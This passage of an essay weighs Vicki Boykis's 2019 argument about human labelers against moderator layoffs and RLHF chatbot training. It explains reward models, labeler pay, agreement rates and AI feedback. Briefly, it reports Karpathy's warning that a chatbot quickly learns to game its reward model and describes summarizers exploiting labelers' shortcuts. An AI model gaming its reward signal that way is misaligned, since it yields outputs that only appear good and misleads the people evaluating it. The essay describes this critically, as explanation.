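Many moderators have lost their jobs. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds in London, as Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds more layoffs in Ireland and Spain. The companies moved some of this work elsewhere, so software did not replace everyone who was laid off. Meta plans to rely less on contractors from outside firms such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). TikTok still had thousands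 of trust and safety staff in late 2025, according to its *Terms of Service Report*.

Bainbridge's argument fits this situation much better than it fits Ring. Meta (2026) announced in March that software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would keep the most complex decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Those people will see fewer ordinary cases, and the layoffs remove colleagues who have seen thousands. They still have it easier than an operator in a failing plant, because they can usually take time over a decision and practice on old posts.

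Automation also spares the remaining moderators some of the worst material. According to Pulse Kenya (2025), TikTok says its moderators' exposure to graphic content fell by 76 percent in a year. None of Boykis's three remedies would have reduced this exposure, because all three assume that people keep doing the work.

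## What evidence about chatbot training shows about her argument

Facebook's moderators produced training data as a by-product of cleaning up a platform, whereas chatbot developers hire people specifically to judge what their models write and use those judgments to change the models. Boykis did not discuss this kind of work in 2019, so it is a good test of how widely her argument applies.

### How preferences become a score

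A language model trained only to predict the next word can continue a text, but it often ignores instructions and readily reproduces abuse and errors. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls RLHF the dominant method of its kind.

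An annotator reads a prompt and two or more outputs and picks the best. Developers ask for a choice instead of a mark because people find it hard to give consistent marks on a fine scale, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each output a score r, and two scores determine how likely an annotator is to prefer output A to output B:

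P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the difference counts, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 73 percent.

If the annotator picks B, to which the reward model assigned only a 27 percent chance, training raises B's score a little and lowers A's. If the annotator picks A instead, the scores move in the opposite direction by a little over a third as much, because the model had assigned that choice a 73 percent chance. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that no annotator has seen.

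In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score to keep the chatbot close to the original model:

r − β × ln(new probability of the text / original probability)

If β is 0.1, a text that has become ten times as probable loses 0.23 points. Without the penalty, the chatbot can start producing strange text that the reward model overrates because annotators never judged anything like it. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, who called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that a chatbot quickly learns to game it.

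### Whose preferences the model learns

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published their paper in September 2019, a month before Boykis's essay. They hired labelers through the company Scale AI and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the labelers' choices. Five thousand comparisons were enough to train it to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. People preferred the result to the original model's text 86 percent of the time.

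Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on 60,000 comparisons by labelers. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and the researchers called them "smart copiers". They suggest two reasons. Their instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Some labelers may also have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the model would then have learned their shortcut. They did not establish which reason mattered more. The labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to let the same labelers train and evaluate a model, since a shared bad habit would improve the score.

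The labelers and the researchers also often disagreed. The researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, but they agreed with the labelers only 38 percent of the time on cheerfulness and 46 percent on one set of summaries. Guessing among the four options would produce 25 percent agreement.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They used a screening test to choose 40 contractors. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes that the contractors came through Upwork and Scale AI, and that OpenAI had to train them too, with an onboarding process and detailed instructions for each task. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

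The contractors contributed example answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked outputs for 33,000 prompts. The final step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. People then preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth as many weights as GPT-3.

ImageNet used about 49,000 workers, so each of these 40 people had far more influence. A second group of labelers, who had produced no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. The model had therefore learned more than the quirks of the original 40, though Ouyang and colleagues called this test preliminary. They also wrote that the method aligns a model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not with human values in general.

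It matters which of the two groups decides. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply independent evidence about what is true or what a community thinks, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. Designers can overrule annotators whenever they disagree in the first role but not in the third, which requires choosing annotators who represent the population. Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI about 100 example comparisons of their own and checked the labelers' choices against theirs, which fits the first role. By that standard, 38 percent agreement is a quality problem. If the labelers had been representatives, it would have been a reason to ask whether the researchers' taste was unusual.

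Boykis's statement that every decision "initially rests on a human being" is true of InstructGPT, but it doesn't distinguish the person who rates answers from the person who writes the rating instructions. This distinction mattered for Google's chatbot raters. In April 2025 they received new guidelines that allowed a chatbot to repeat hate speech a user had typed, as long as the chatbot did not generate the hate speech itself. One rater said that answers she would have had to reject a year earlier were now fine, a change that did not depend on her own opinion of them.

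### What annotators earn

In January 2023, *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama had labeled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI, for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The reporter, Billy Perrigo, interviewed four of them and saw payslips and internal documents. Sama said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax, and OpenAI said Sama was responsible for their pay. Later accounts often gave only the top of *TIME*'s range, as in the Bloomberg passage quoted in FlowingData's *Manual data labeling behind the AI* (2023). The range is plausible, since the journalist Josh Dzieza also says in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* that annotators he met in Kenya made a dollar or two an hour.

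The Kenyan workers' labels trained a detector for harmful text. Their work was closer to ImageNet's labeling than to RLHF, so it is strong evidence about pay for the labor behind ChatGPT but weak evidence about whose preferences the chatbot learned.

The Guardian's September 2025 report on Google's raters comes closer to RLHF. Casilli (2025), a sociologist quoted in the article, reprinted it in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The reporter, Varsha Bansal, spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor whose more specialized "super raters" numbered almost 2,000 at their peak. The workers she interviewed said pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for super raters, some of whom had doctorates. One rater's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating an answer of about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another had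 to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, though she was not an expert on the subject.

GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, these raters test its systems rather than produce training data. The interviews don't show whether this is the case. One rater described choosing between two answers to the same prompt, which is how annotators produce RLHF data, but developers also use that format for testing. Ratings used only for testing would still affect what users get if Google used them to choose which version to release.

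Google's account plays down the raters' role, and some researchers accuse the whole industry of doing the same. In a press article excerpted on the site of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, the researcher Sasha Luccioni calls targeted human feedback "the single most impactful change" behind the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. She probably overstates its effect, because GPT-4 was also trained with far more text and computing power.

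The largest of the three samples comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and three unpaid hours of waiting averages $13.59 an hour.

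The organizers found respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. The sample also includes content moderators, search raters and technical writers. The responses show that badly paid data work exists in the United States as well as in Kenya, but $15 is not a reliable estimate of a typical chatbot annotator's pay.

These reports also connect pay and conditions with the quality of the labels, a link Boykis did not make. More than half of the survey respondents who had to meet average task times said the times were often too short to do the task accurately. A worker at the contractor Telus described having five paid minutes to check a video that could last three hours. At GlobalLogic, raters who disagreed had to meet to reach a consensus, and one said the more domineering person bullied the other into changing the answer.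 Agreement reached this way doesn't make two ratings more reliable than one. Nobody in these reports compared rushed ratings with careful ones, so how much this worsened the models is unknown.

### What machines have taken over

Developers can replace annotators with a language model that compares outputs, and a reward model then learns from its choices. *Annotation for AI doesn't scale*, an article by the investor Amplify Partners, quotes a paper that found this method, called AI feedback, about as good as human feedback for summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. This is strong evidence that a person doesn't have to make each judgment, but weaker evidence that people are no longer involved, since somebody still tells the judging model what to prefer, and that model may have learned from human comparisons.

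For other tasks, a program can check the chatbot's answers, so no person needs to judge them. It can check whether the answer to a math problem is correct or, in an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, whether each sentence of a poem about a goldfish starts with the letter g. The chatbot can then practice on thousands of such tasks and learn from the results.

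In its July 2025 essay "Sweatshop data is over", the startup Mechanize concluded from such developments that models no longer need cheap labels for simple things like cats and dogs, according to TIME's summary in *The future of 'sweatshop data'*. It said they need difficult tasks from highly skilled specialists, who will not accept poverty wages. Mechanize had an interest in this conclusion because it was building training tasks for AI companies.

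Perrigo, who wrote the newsletter, agreed that the big money had moved to expert data but disagreed that the low-paid work had disappeared. He quotes Milagros Miceli, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, who saw the number of data workers growing. Many people who had moderated posts and labeled data were now checking the output of AI models. Miceli gives no count, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity say there is too little public data to determine the size of the workforce. Perrigo also cited content moderation as work that had resisted full automation, but it is a much weaker example now that Meta and TikTok have automated more of it.

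The essay's claim about wages does not fit GlobalLogic, which paid physicists with doctorates a starting wage of $21 an hour. A biologist in the union survey said that people with and without doctorates ended up doing the same tasks. Some experts are offered more. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes answering an advertisement for $50 an hour, but reviewing other people's questions paid $25, and a question that turned out to be too easy paid nothing. It also predicts that the work will undermine itself, because a model trained on good human examples can produce more of them at much lower cost.

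By 2026 the shift from human to AI comparisons had gone far, though Lambert writes that the balance between the two behind the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons altogether, partly because a smaller contract costs about $500,000 for roughly six weeks of data deliveries. But according to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the data for the most popular models, and developers now also want people to write prompts and tasks at the limit of what a model can do.

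On some projects, a specialist spends several hours writing a question, an ideal answer and a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A model can then grade any number of answers against the checklist. Fewer people write this material than labeled ImageNet's pictures, and each choice they make, including a mistaken one, affects much more of the training.

### Did Boykis anticipate this?

Crediting Boykis with anticipating the debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback goes too far. She made no forecast in her 2019 essay and never mentioned people judging a model's outputs. She could have, since OpenAI's paper had just come out and researchers had been using the method on Atari games and simulated robots since 2017. Her essay also had little influence on the dispute over annotators' wages, a subject she covered in a few words.

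Her question about whose choices a model reflects does apply well to chatbots. InstructGPT reflects the choices of 40 contractors, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who wrote most of the prompts. But a preference between two answers is harder to check than a label on a picture. Anyone can see that a photograph of an old pot does not show a person from ancient times. If two annotators disagree about whether a blunt answer is better than a tactful one, there may be no mistake, and it matters more who had the right to decide.

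Boykis seems not to have taken the argument in this direction. No title or opening line in her newsletter archive from 2023 to November 2026 mentions annotators, and neither do the issues closest to the subject. In *What we don't talk about when we talk about building AI apps* (Boykis, 2023), the neglected problems are all technical, such as slow builds and enormous software packages. In *Dead Internet Souls* (Boykis, 2024), she mourns an internet that "was made of people" and is filling up with generated text. In *Walking around the app* (Boykis, 2025), she urges developers to use their own products every day, which makes them the evaluators. She did know about RLHF, because *Normcore LLM Reads*, a reading list she keeps under the user name veekaybee, has a section on it.

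Boykis's recent writing about human labor is mostly about engineers. In her April 2026 keynote, she compared programmers who leave their work entirely to AI with NASA in the periods when it handed much of its engineering to subcontractors and lost the people who understood its systems. In a note above the published text, she wrote that the content had taken 13 years. She spent two months drafting the talk by hand and three hours correcting the transcript, while a language model took about ten minutes to divide it into paragraphs and prepare the slides.
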